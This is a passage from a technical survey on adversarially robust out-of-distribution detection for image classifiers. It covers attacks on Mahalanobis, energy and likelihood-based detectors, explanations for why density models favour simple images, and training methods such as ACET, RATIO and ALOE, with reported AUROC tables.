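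Methods other than small pixel changes can also expose such failures. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) searched several families of altered and generated outliers for those that best fooled each of ten strong detectors. Every detector did notably worse in more than one of these tests, and some accepted images simply because of their colour.

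### Large pretrained models

Classifiers first trained on millions of varied images have much better features, and detectors built on them perform far better on unaltered images. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) asked whether these detectors are also harder to attack. His main model was a large vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It was pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-100. Using the Mahalanobis score, it separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 98.0, above a human benchmark of about 96.

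Fort then altered 128 CIFAR-10 images to pass as CIFAR-100, the in-distribution (ID) set, whose images he left unchanged. His attack took 30 small steps along the sign of the gradient. With no pixel value changed by more than 1/255, the AUROC of the highest softmax probability fell from 94.3 to 27.5, and that of the Mahalanobis score fell from 98.0 to 41.3. The relative Mahalanobis score, a variant that subtracts the distance to the ID data as a whole, ignoring classes, fell less, from 97.1 to 71.8. Images of house numbers are easier to tell from CIFAR-100 than CIFAR-10 images are, but this did not protect against the attack, which lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC on them from 99.4 to 34.5.

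Much of the damage depends on whether the attacker changes the image before or after it is enlarged. The transformer takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the 32 × 32 CIFAR images and attacked the enlarged versions. This gives the attacker 144 times as many values to change and allows fine patterns that enlargement cannot produce. When he restricted the changes to the original 32 × 32 pixels, the Mahalanobis score fell only to 93.1 and the relative version to 90.1, and their order reversed.

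The stronger attack is the realistic one for photographs that were originally large, while the weaker one is closer to the attacks allowed in other CIFAR studies. The weaker attack's result may also be too favourable, because it comes from only 32 images and a short search that Fort did not design to find the worst case.

Averaging the scores of two different pretrained models helped somewhat. On enlarged images, the Mahalanobis scores fell to 56.1 and 54.9 when Fort attacked each model separately, but only to 68.7 when he attacked their average. With the relative Mahalanobis score, the average fell to 78.6.

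Fort also tested a detector based on CLIP, a vision-language model that rates how well an image matches a piece of text. Its score is the best match with any CIFAR-100 class name minus the best match with any CIFAR-10 class name, so the detector is given the OOD classes in advance. Even with this information, its AUROC fell from 94.7 to below 10 under attack, the worst result of any method he tried. Training on text is evidently not enough to make a detector robust. But Fort tested only one early model under one simple attack, so the result may not hold for later vision-language detectors.

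### Post-hoc detectors and altered ID images

Post-hoc detectors, such as ODIN and the energy score, add a score to a trained classifier without retraining it. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 of them on attack detection, which involves no altered OOD images. They altered ID images within an l∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet so that the classifier chose the wrong class, then checked whether the detectors flagged the altered images.

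The results still show how easily some scores change. On the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, PGD reduced the AUROC to 0.12% for the energy score and 4.1% for the highest softmax probability. Almost every altered image therefore looked more ID-like than the genuine ones, even though the attack aimed only to cause a wrong answer. The attack probably raised the output of a wrong class enough to raise the energy score too. An attacker could exploit the same sensitivity to raise the score of an OOD image.

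The Mahalanobis detector was the exception in the same test, with an AUROC of 99.95, but its AUROC fell to 49.2 against DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Neither attack targeted the detector itself. Chen et al. and Fort each attacked the Mahalanobis score directly and brought the AUROC below 50, so the 99.95 is not evidence of worst-case robustness.

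Lorenz and colleagues also point out that OpenOOD, the standard benchmark for comparing OOD detectors, covered only natural changes in the data, not attacks. A detector's rank on the benchmark therefore doesn't measure its worst-case performance. Developers of recent post-hoc detectors mostly test them on ImageNet, whereas robust detectors are usually tested on CIFAR-10, so the two groups often have no test in common.

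## Why do likelihood-based detectors fail, with and without an attack?

Likelihood-based detectors flag images to which a model assigns low density. This avoids a weakness of confidence scores, which only compare classes with one another. But even without an attack, several standard models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own photographs.

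Researchers usually report densities in bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

Here D is the number of values in the image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Fewer bits per dimension means a more probable image. Small differences add up over all the values, so a gap of 0.1 bits per dimension is about 307 bits for the whole image, which makes one image about 2³⁰⁷ times as probable as the other.

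### Where the density comes from

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts an image one value at a time, using the values that came before:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

If the model assigns the first value a probability of 1/4 and the second a probability of 1/8 given the first, encoding the pair takes 2 + 3 = 5 bits, or 2.5 bits per dimension. An image therefore gets a high density when each value is easy to predict from the earlier ones.

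A normalizing flow, such as Glow or RealNVP, transforms the image x into a vector z of the same size through a series of reversible steps. It assumes that z follows a standard Gaussian distribution, so the density of the image is

log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

The first term is larger when z is closer to the centre of the Gaussian. The second corrects for stretching by the flow. If the flow doubles all distances in one direction, the images are packed twice as tightly as their transformed versions, so their density is twice as high.

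A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which turns an image into a distribution q(z | x) over short codes, and a decoder, which tries to reconstruct the image from a code. Computing the exact density would mean adding up the contributions of all possible codes, which is infeasible. The VAE instead provides a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ average over codes z from q of log p(x | z) − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

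The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is large when the image needs an unusual code.

An energy-based model can use any network that outputs a single number, the energy E(x):

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible images, and nobody can compute it for a large network. A detector can rank images without Z because it is the same for every image. Training is harder because a network trained only to lower the energy of the training images could do so by lowering the energy of every image. Training must therefore also raise the energy of other images.

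### The failure on unaltered images

*WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) was among the first papers to report that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher densities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same at about the same time. In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021), a PixelCNN averaged 3.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.13 on house numbers, so the log-likelihood of the OOD images was about 3,000 bits higher per image on average.

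Du, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model*, compared how well the densities of six models trained on CIFAR-10 detect OOD images. The table gives each model's AUROC on unaltered images. PixelCNN++ is an improved PixelCNN, and the last four models are energy-based. The interpolations are blends of CIFAR-10 images.

| OOD images | PixelCNN++ | Glow | IGEBM | JEM | VERA | Du and colleagues |
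|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 32 | 24 | 63 | 67 | 83 | 91 |
| Textures | 33 | 27 | 48 | 60 | – | 88 |
| Interpolations | 71 | 51 | 70 | 65 | 86 | 65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63 | 55 | 50 | 67 | 73 | 83 |

JEM also learned from the class labels, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others. The exact values depend on the trained model. Other groups report an AUROC between 5 and 8.3 for Glow on house numbers, rather than 24, but all of these values are far below chance.

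Reversing the decisions of a detector with an AUROC this low on unaltered images would catch house numbers but accept other OOD images. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) tested a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 against eleven other datasets. The model's AUROC was 8.3 for house numbers and 2.4 for images of a single colour, but 100 for random noise, all of which a reversed detector would accept.

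The failure is also asymmetric, which any explanation has to account for. Models trained on photographs of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) give higher densities to handwritten digits (MNIST), which are simpler, but models trained on the digits don't make the opposite mistake. Similarly, models trained on CIFAR-10 give higher densities to images of house numbers, but models trained on house numbers don't give higher densities to CIFAR-10.

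### Neighbouring pixels and simple images

One explanation is that the density mostly measures how well a model can predict pixels from their neighbours, which has little to do with what the image shows. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) gives evidence for this from the layers of flows. Each layer of a RealNVP changes part of the image based on the rest, and the density is high when the layer can predict the part it changes. In a flow trained only on images of clothing, the layers accurately predicted missing pixels of handwritten digits, because a pixel surrounded by black pixels is usually black in both datasets.

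Zhang and colleagues tested the idea more directly by building an autoregressive model similar to PixelCNN but limited to predicting each pixel from those at most three rows or columns away. Images generated by this local model had plausible textures but no recognisable objects. The researchers trained it on CIFAR-10 and compared its bits per dimension with those of a full PixelCNN.

| Test images | Full model | Local model |
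|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| House numbers | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 3.33 | 3.35 |

The full model did better on CIFAR-10 than the model that cannot represent a truck or a digit, so it had learned something about the larger structure of those images. But both models gave house numbers the same high density.

Serrà and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to image complexity, which they measured as file size after lossless compression, such as with PNG. Across their datasets, the correlation between this size and the log-density under models trained on CIFAR-10 was stronger than −0.9. File size would therefore perform about the same as the density at detecting OOD images.

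They also varied complexity on its own by averaging random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, until the image had a single colour. The density rose steadily as the blocks grew, although every image was equally unlike a CIFAR-10 photograph. This fits the evidence about neighbouring pixels, since large blocks make a pixel easier to predict from the one beside it.

### Could a perfect model fail too?

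Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer an explanation that does not depend on any fault in the model. For images from a distribution Q, the average log-density under a model is

average of log p(x) = −KL( Q ‖ model ) − H(Q)

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which measures how varied and unpredictable its images are. A dataset can therefore score well either by resembling the training data or by having low entropy.

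Suppose an ID source produces picture A half the time and each of eight other pictures one time in 16. A perfect model of this source gives A a log-probability of −1 bit and each of the others −4 bits, so ID pictures average −2.5 bits. An OOD source that always produces A averages −1 bit, which is higher. A source's average log-probability is minus the sum of its entropy and its divergence from the model. The OOD source has 1 bit of divergence and zero entropy, while the ID source has zero divergence and 2.5 bits of entropy.

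Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also bound how often an OOD image scores higher than an ID image, because a higher average doesn't guarantee that most OOD images score higher. If the OOD image's log-density minus the ID image's has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the OOD image scores higher with a probability of at least 1 − σ²/μ². When μ is three times σ, this bound is about 89%. They did not measure the datasets' entropies, which is hard to do for images, so their argument shows that entropy can cause the failure but not how much of it entropy causes.

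The example also assumes that the OOD and ID sources can produce the same picture. If no house number could come from the CIFAR-10 distribution, a perfect model would give every house number a density of zero, and detection would be easy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept this point and conclude that poor model fit may be part of the problem.

A related explanation is that a distribution's samples can almost never fall near its point of highest density. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST handwritten digit. The density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √784 = 28 units away, where the density is lower by a factor of about 10¹⁷⁰. They lie there because there is so much more space at that distance. This region is called the typical set. An OOD image nearer the centre would be highly unusual but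 have a higher density than any typical sample.

In a flow trained on CIFAR-10, typical images should lie about √3,072 = 55.4 units from the centre of the latent space. Choi and colleagues found that their Glow models placed CIFAR-10, house numbers and faces at average distances between 42 and 54. When they scored images by how close they were to the expected distance, the AUROC was 74.4 for house numbers but only 22.9 for faces. Typical sets explain why an image with high density may not be typical, but these flows placed even their own training data closer to the centre than expected.

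Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the problem to how the model fits the data. A distribution that put all its density on the training images would have the highest training likelihood. Flows fall far short of this, and many different distributions reach the same lower likelihood. Which one a flow learns depends on its architecture, and the usual architectures favour predicting pixels from their neighbours. In their experiments, flows could give one dataset a high density and another a low one when explicitly trained to do so. Narrowing the subnetworks that predict pixels also helped a flow trained on clothing images detect handwritten digits.

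These explanations overlap, since a smooth image has predictable pixels and compresses well, and a collection of smooth images tends to have low entropy. They differ mainly on whether a better density model would solve the problem. Under the entropy and typical-set arguments, even a perfect model can fail. If the cause is poor fit, a perfect model would succeed whenever the datasets do not overlap. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the most direct evidence is the local model, which uses only nearby pixels and still reproduces the failure in full. This suggests that the failure comes from what current models learn rather than from a limit of density itself.

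### Correcting the density

If simple images get too high a density, a detector can subtract the part of the density that comes from simplicity. Serrà and colleagues estimate this part with a compressor. Written so that higher means more ID-like, their score is

s(x) = L(x) − (−log₂ p(x) / D)

where L(x) is the size of the compressed image in bits per dimension. The score is the number of bits per dimension that the trained model saves compared with a general-purpose compressor. Zhang and colleagues' averages show how it works. A compressor called FLIF needs 4.19 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.93 for house numbers, while their PixelCNN needs 3.12 and 2.13. The model therefore saves 1.07 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.80 on house numbers, which reverses the wrong order. With Glow and FLIF, Serrà and colleagues raised the AUROC on house numbers from 8.3 to 95.0. On CIFAR-100, however, it rose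 only from 58.2 to 73.6, and with PixelCNN++ only from 52.6 to 53.5.

A likelihood ratio uses a second generative model in place of the compressor:

s(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

Ren and colleagues proposed this method in 2019. They trained the background model on randomly perturbed copies of the ID images so it would learn general image statistics but not the objects. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 91.2 for the method on house numbers. Their own version uses the local model as the background and reaches 96.9, compared with 11.3 for the density of the full model alone. This version works because, as the earlier table shows, the full model needs 0.13 fewer bits per dimension than the local one on CIFAR-10, but only 0.02 fewer on faces and no fewer on house numbers.

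Likelihood ratios also fit the entropy explanation. The entropy H(Q) lowers the average log-density under both models by the same amount, so it cancels in the log-ratio. The average log-ratio then depends on how much closer the OOD data is to one model than to the other. The choice of background model therefore matters, and some researchers have trained it on Tiny Images, which adds outlier data to a method that otherwise needs none.

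Corrections of this kind work less well with VAEs, according to Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*. One reason is that a VAE separates datasets less. In their tests, CIFAR-10 and house numbers were 1.4 bits per dimension apart under Glow but only 0.49 apart under a VAE. They proposed a score that asks how much the VAE's bound on an image would improve if the encoder were tuned to that image alone:

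regret(x) = bound with the encoding tuned to x − bound with the ordinary encoding

The decoder stays fixed because otherwise the model could learn to reproduce almost any single image. An ID image should gain little because the encoder has already learned to handle similar images, so a high regret suggests that an image is OOD. On house numbers, using regret raised a VAE's AUROC from 16.1 to 87.6. However, the detector must run a separate optimisation for every image.

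The typicality test, which Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019, stops treating high density as a good sign. It compares the average log-density of a batch of test images with the average for the training data:

distance = | average log p(x) over the batch − average log p(x) over the training data |

The test marks a batch as OOD if its average density is far above or below that of the training data, so it can flag house numbers for being too probable. It needs several images that are all ID or all OOD, which few applications can guarantee. It also fails if the OOD images have the same average density as the training data. Choi and colleagues apply a similar idea to single images, using a score based on distance from the centre. Its AUROC on house numbers is 74.4, well below those of the ratio methods.

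Choi and colleagues' preferred score uses several models, trained separately on the same data:

s(x) = average of log p(x) over the models − variance of log p(x) over the models

The method is called WAIC, after a statistical criterion. With five Glow models, the AUROC on house numbers rose to 100, from 7.5 for a single model. The researchers had expected WAIC to fail because it ignores typical sets. It apparently works because the models' likelihoods differ more on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 images. With VAEs trained on clothing, the AUROC on handwritten digits was only 76.6.

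### Do energy-based models do better?

Energy-based models seem to have an advantage because their training includes a search for images to which the model wrongly assigns high probability. In contrastive divergence, the usual method, a sampling procedure moves images towards low energy. Training then raises the energy of these images and lowers the energy of real ones. This could remove some of the false high-density regions that remain in other models.

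Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, applied this to a classifier. Their model, JEM, defines the log-density from the classifier's raw outputs:

log p(x) = log( exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x)) ) − log Z

Apart from the constant log Z, this is the energy score that Liu and colleagues later used for OOD detection. Training an ordinary classifier doesn't tie the overall level of its outputs to how probable an image is, whereas JEM's training adjusts that level.

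1. Take a batch of labelled training images and compute the usual classification loss.
2. Take starting images from a store of 10,000 samples left over from earlier steps. With a probability of 5%, start from uniform random noise instead.
3. Move each starting image through 20 steps of Langevin sampling, which follows the gradient uphill in log-density and adds a little noise at each step: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · ∇ log p(xₜ) + σ · noise.
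4. Adjust the network to lower the classification loss, raise the log-density of the training images and lower that of the samples.
5. Return the samples to the store.

Most chains continue from the store, so a sample may have moved through hundreds of steps since it began as noise. The constant Z disappears from the gradients, so it doesn't have to be computed during training. The procedure is unstable, however. Grathwohl and colleagues' models regularly diverged, and the team had to restart them with different settings. JEM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for a standard classifier.

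The following table gives AUROCs from their tests on unaltered images, for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Score | House numbers | Interpolations | CIFAR-100 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density, Glow | 5 | 51 | 55 | 57 |
| Density, JEM | 67 | 65 | 67 | 75 |
| Highest class probability, ordinary classifier | 93 | 77 | 85 | 62 |
| Highest class probability, JEM | 89 | 75 | 87 | 79 |
| Gradient norm, JEM | 83 | 78 | 82 | 79 |

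On every dataset, JEM's density detected out-of-distribution images better than Glow's did, but the highest class probability from JEM's classifier detected them better than either density.

Grathwohl and colleagues also proposed a score based on typical sets, the negative gradient norm −‖∇ log p(x)‖. A point with high density but little probability around it should have a steep slope nearby, so a steep slope lowers an image's score. This score did better than the density, but it could be risky against an attacker. The gradient is zero at a peak of the density, so an altered image that reached a peak would get the best possible score.

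Du and colleagues traced part of the instability of such training to a gradient term that most earlier researchers had left out. This term accounts for how changing the energy also changes the samples. They estimated it, and also randomly recoloured, flipped, rescaled and blurred the stored samples so that the sampling would reach a wider range of images. Their AUROC of 91 on house numbers is the best in the earlier table. They attribute it to fewer false high-density regions, but did not test this explanation separately.

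Energy-based models have no consistent advantage. IGEBM was at chance on CIFAR-100, where PixelCNN++ had an AUROC of 63, and even Du and colleagues' newer model did worse than PixelCNN++ on interpolations. Energy-based models mostly avoid the extreme failure on house numbers, but their performance depends heavily on the training method and the OOD dataset.

### Raising the density of an OOD image

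A worst-case AUROC is never higher than the clean one, so even without running an attack, we know that Glow's worst case on house numbers is at most 24, or at most 8.3 by the other groups' figures. An attack is more informative where the density works well, as it does on random noise.

Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, adapted PGD to flows by replacing the classification loss with the log-density. The attack raises the log-density of an OOD image, or lowers that of an ID image so that the detector would reject it. On CIFAR-10, they changed each pixel value by at most eight brightness steps.

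Pope and colleagues' attack started from an image of uniform noise and found a version that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 scored at 4.2 bits per dimension. Real CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.4, which they considered about the same. Noise averaged 9.38 in Xiao and colleagues' tests of another Glow model, so the attack probably removed most of the gap. But Pope and colleagues demonstrated the attack on individual noise images and gave no AUROC. The altered image also still scored worse than the average real image, so a well-placed threshold might catch some of these images.

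They measured attacks on ID images in more detail. The table gives the average bits per dimension of CIFAR-10 test images under an ordinary Glow model and two models with different defences. The attack may change each pixel value by at most the number of brightness steps shown.

| Training of the model | Unaltered | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.4 | 6.3 | 14 | 320 | 2,000,000 |
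| Adversarial | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Hybrid | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

An adversarial change of two brightness steps, which a person could hardly see, made the ordinary model assign photographs a lower likelihood than Xiao and colleagues' Glow assigns to pure noise. Random changes have much less effect. For a RealNVP trained on faces, random noise of up to eight brightness steps raised the average score from 2.9 to 5.8, while a 50-iteration adversarial search raised it to 24.9 (higher scores mean less probable images).

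Pope and colleagues' analysis of a simple Gaussian model helps to explain this sensitivity. Starting from the mean, a shift of a given size lowers the density most in the direction in which the data varies least. If the standard deviation in that direction is 0.01, a shift of 0.03 lowers the log-density by 3²/2 = 4.5. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are so similar that there are many directions in which real images hardly vary, and an attack can combine small shifts in all of them. The statistics that give smooth images of house numbers their high density probably also make the density easy to attack.

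### What robust training of a flow achieves

Pope and colleagues used adversarial training to teach a flow to assign high densities to altered ID images. The flow became far less sensitive to such alterations, but its score on unaltered images worsened from 3.4 to 4.7 bits per dimension. Their hybrid version, trained on equal numbers of altered and unaltered ID images, was almost as robust, and its score worsened only from 3.4 to 3.6.

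These figures may overstate how well the defence works, because the training used a ten-step search, which can fall well short of the worst change. On the RealNVP for faces, ten steps raised the average only to 14.3, while 50 steps raised it to 24.9.

It is also unclear how much adversarial training helps OOD detection. In the simplest Gaussian case, with equal variance in every direction, Pope and colleagues showed that it leaves the mean unchanged and increases the variance, which flattens the density. In one dimension, moving from 2 to 3 units from the mean lowers the log-density by 2.5 when the variance is 1, but only by 0.625 when the variance is 4.

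But flattening reduces the difference between ID and OOD points in the same proportion. Whatever the variance, points closer to the mean have higher densities than points farther away, so flattening changes neither the order of the points nor the AUROC, with or without an attack. A deep flow is more complicated, and training might change its ranking. Still, stable densities for ID images alone do not show that a detector has become more robust, and hybrid training does not directly keep the density low around an OOD image.

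JEM's training lowers the density of some images that are not ID, and its sampling resembles PGD. Grathwohl and colleagues pointed out this similarity, and later researchers used it to learn energy functions through adversarial training. But JEM's sampling chains start from noise and can move any distance, while an attacker starts from an OOD photograph and stays within a small radius of it. JEM's training may therefore never sample images close to an OOD photograph, such as one of a house number.

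Grathwohl and colleagues' robustness tests mainly attacked JEM's classification of ID images. They also started from noise and altered it until a model classified it as a car with more than 90% confidence. With an ordinary classifier, the resulting images were still shapeless noise, whereas JEM's had features of cars. This is encouraging, but the search could change the image by any amount and raised the class probability rather than the density. It therefore does not test whether small changes to an OOD photograph can raise the density JEM assigns to it.

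### Attacking a corrected score

The AUROCs above for the complexity score, the likelihood ratios and likelihood regret all come from unaltered images. Choi and colleagues also tested WAIC on images altered by a single gradient step to raise the likelihood bound under VAEs trained on handwritten digits or clothing. The bound's AUROC fell to 0 for digits and 0.1 for clothing, while WAIC's stayed at 100 for both.

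Choi and colleagues describe an attack on the likelihood bound, not on WAIC, so WAIC's result of 100 doesn't show that it is robust. In the same test, a score based only on the KL term of the bound also stayed at 100. They explain that the attack mainly improved the other, larger term.

WAIC is a smooth function of the image, so an attacker who knew that the detector used it could run PGD to raise the average density and lower the variance at the same time. The attack would have to fool all the models at once, which is probably harder than fooling one. Fort's attack on the average of two pretrained classifiers suggests that using several models makes an attack harder but does not prevent it.

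An attacker can raise a likelihood ratio by raising the input's density under the main model or lowering it under the background model. If both densities depend mainly on nearby pixels, as the local model's results suggest, it may be hard to change one without changing the other. This could make the ratio more robust than the density alone, but confirming it would require an attack on the ratio itself.

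The complexity score and likelihood regret would be harder to test fairly. A compressor such as FLIF has no gradient, so the attacker would need either a smooth substitute for PGD or a search that uses only scores, such as Square Attack. The gradient of the regret must account for how the tuned encoding changes with the image. An attack that skipped this step would take less computation but might greatly overstate the detector's robustness.

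## Is a robust classifier enough, or must outliers be perturbed in training too?

A robust classifier detects perturbed OOD images far better than an ordinary one, but still not well enough to be useful. Augustin and colleagues trained classifiers on perturbed ID images alone, within an l2 radius of 0.5, and then attacked OOD images within a radius of 1.0. The worst-case AUROC averaged 57.4 on CIFAR-10, 51.1 on house numbers and 29.9 on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.6, 8.5 and 0.4 for ordinary classifiers. Adding perturbed outliers to the same training raised these averages to 83.6, 97.5 and 55.5.

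### Why a stable answer can still be overconfident

Whether an altered OOD image gets past a confidence-based detector depends on how confident the classifier is about the original image and how much a small change can raise that confidence. Adversarial training on ID images mostly affects the size of that increase.

Suppose such training ensures that no change within the radius moves the gap between a two-class classifier's outputs by more than 1. A photograph of a dog has a gap of 5, which gives a confidence of 99.3%. An opponent can reduce the gap to 4, but the classifier still labels it "dog". A house number has a gap of 4.5, or 98.9% confidence. An opponent can raise that gap to 5.5, or 99.6%, which is higher than the confidence for the unaltered dog. Neither image's predicted class has changed, so the classifier still meets the requirement for robust classification. If the house number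 had started with a gap of 0, the same change would have raised its confidence only from 50% to 73%.

A robust classifier's training objective does not require low confidence on out-of-distribution (OOD) images such as house numbers. In Augustin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the average confidence on unaltered OOD images was 62.0% for the ordinary classifier and 55.8% for the robust one. Adding perturbed outliers to training lowered it to 31.9%.

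A larger training radius makes the classifier more stable but worse at detecting unperturbed outliers. When Augustin and colleagues raised the ID radius from 0.25 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the worst-case AUROC rose from 42.0 to 57.4, while the clean AUROC fell from 92.7 to 88.9. The worst-case AUROC can never exceed the clean AUROC, so raising the radius further would probably bring diminishing returns.

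Robust classifiers also tend to be worse at clean detection on ImageNet. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 classifiers that shared one architecture but differed in training, including a group trained against PGD. Most of that group were less accurate than the standard model, which classified 76.2% of images correctly. Among models below that accuracy, less accurate ones tended to have lower AUROC across 21 post-hoc detectors (a correlation of 0.38). The effect was strong for the highest softmax probability and modest for some scores based on distances between internal features. The tests used unaltered images, so they are evidence of how ID-only adversarial training harms clean detection, but not of how much it helps under attack.

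### How ACET and RATIO train on outliers

Outlier exposure lowers confidence at each outlier but does not limit how steeply it rises nearby. ACET applies the same loss to the worst point in the outlier's neighbourhood instead. Let U(z) be the outlier term of the outlier exposure loss, computed for an image z. It is smallest when the classifier favours no class. The ACET objective, which training minimises, is

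average over ID images of [ −log p_y(x) ] + λ · average over outliers of [ max of U(z) over z within εₒ of x′ ]

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on an unaltered ID image x with label y. The second term penalises the classifier for its prediction on z, the image near an outlier x′ on which the classifier is furthest from undecided. Without the maximum over z, this objective would be outlier exposure.

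RATIO also replaces each ID image with its worst neighbour:

average over ID images of [ max of −log p_y(z) over z within εᵢ of x ] + λ · average over outliers of [ max of U(z) over z within εₒ of x′ ]

The two radii can differ. For CIFAR and house numbers, Augustin and colleagues set εₒ to 1.0 and εᵢ to 0.25 or 0.5, naming the models RATIO-0.25 and RATIO-0.5. The weight λ represents the expected number of outliers per ID image.

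Hein and colleagues' original version of ACET penalised the highest class log-probability at the worst point instead of U. Augustin and colleagues found this loss harder to optimise and used U for both methods. Both losses are smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability.

One step of RATIO training on CIFAR-10 works as follows.

1. Take 128 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 128 outliers from Tiny Images.
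2. For each CIFAR-10 image, run seven steps of PGD within εᵢ, raising the output of the strongest wrong class relative to the correct one. Keep the worst image found along the way.
3. For each outlier, run at least 20 steps of PGD within a radius of 1.0, raising U. Again keep the worst image.
4. Compute the classification loss on the altered CIFAR-10 images and U on the altered outliers, and add them.
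5. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the total.

Each PGD step has a length of 0.1, so 20 steps are more than enough to cross the outlier radius. But Augustin and colleagues found that a 20-step search often missed the maximum as the network improved, so they raised the number of steps in stages to as many as 40. If each search step takes one pass through the network and the final loss takes one more, an ID image and its outlier together need 29 to 49 passes. ID-only adversarial training needs eight passes per ID image, and ordinary training needs one.

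### What each part contributes on CIFAR-10

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack is the share of ID images that the classifier still labels correctly after changes within an l2 radius of 0.5.

| Training | ID images | Outliers | Clean AUROC | Worst-case AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | None | 94.2 | 1.6 | 96.2 | 0.0 |
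| Outlier exposure | Clean | Clean | 96.5 | 8.7 | 96.4 | 0.0 |
| ID-only adversarial, radius 0.5 | Perturbed | None | 88.9 | 57.4 | 90.8 | 70.4 |
| ACET | Clean | Perturbed | 94.7 | 81.9 | 94.1 | 52.3 |
| RATIO-0.25 | Perturbed | Perturbed | 95.0 | 84.3 | 93.5 | 70.5 |
| RATIO-0.5 | Perturbed | Perturbed | 95.6 | 83.6 | 91.1 | 73.3 |

Perturbing the outliers during training makes by far the largest difference, raising the worst-case AUROC from 8.7 with outlier exposure to 81.9 with ACET. Perturbing the ID images as well adds at most 2.4 points.

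Even that small gain is uncertain, because the ACET model was a smaller network than the others and had less than half as many passes through the data. On house numbers, where all the methods used the same network, RATIO-0.25 scored 97.5 and ACET 96.0. That lead came entirely from smoothed noise, one of the six OOD datasets, and the two methods were practically equal on the other five. When an opponent can alter only OOD images, perturbing outliers in training seems to provide nearly all of the detector's robustness, and perturbing ID images mainly makes the classification robust.

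### Perturbed ID images with clean outliers

The table has no row for training on perturbed ID images and clean outliers. This combination might be enough, because adversarial training could make the classifier's predictions stable under perturbation while outlier exposure lowers its confidence on outliers.

Chen and colleagues tested this in their work on ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure). ALOE's objective has the same form as RATIO's. It measures changes in the l∞ norm rather than l2, uses the same radius for ID images and outliers, and gives the outlier term a weight of 0.5. The table gives the AUROC on clean images, then after an attack that changes both ID and OOD images by at most 1/255.

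| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed ID images only | 87.2 → 66.7 | 71.8 → 41.3 | 98.7 → 94.8 |
| Perturbed ID images, clean outliers | 97.8 → 78.4 | 84.6 → 53.8 | 99.9 → 98.4 |
| ALOE: both perturbed | 98.3 → 91.3 | 83.7 → 61.2 | 99.8 → 99.0 |

Training on clean outliers helped, and training on perturbed outliers helped more. On CIFAR-10, perturbing the outliers added 13 points of AUROC under attack but had little effect on clean AUROC, so the gain came from keeping confidence low around each outlier as well as at the outlier itself.

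The difference is even clearer at a practical threshold, one that accepts 95% of altered CIFAR-10 images. The detector trained with clean outliers accepted 89% of altered OOD images, while ALOE still accepted 54%, even though the opponent could change each pixel value by only one brightness step. Applying ODIN's score to the ALOE classifier reduced its acceptance rate to 42%.

The order of the three methods stayed the same at larger radii. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were 48.0, 59.2 and 75.5. ALOE scored only 73.5 at 3/255. A perfect attack on a single model could not produce a lower score at the smaller radius, so either Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each radius or their ten-step attack missed some worst-case perturbations. They also ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

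### Larger images and more classes

RATIO did much worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Its worst-case AUROC, averaged over six OOD datasets, was 55.5, far above the 14.6 for outlier exposure but only slightly better than guessing. RATIO-0.5 detected uniform noise almost perfectly, and without that dataset the average would be about 47.

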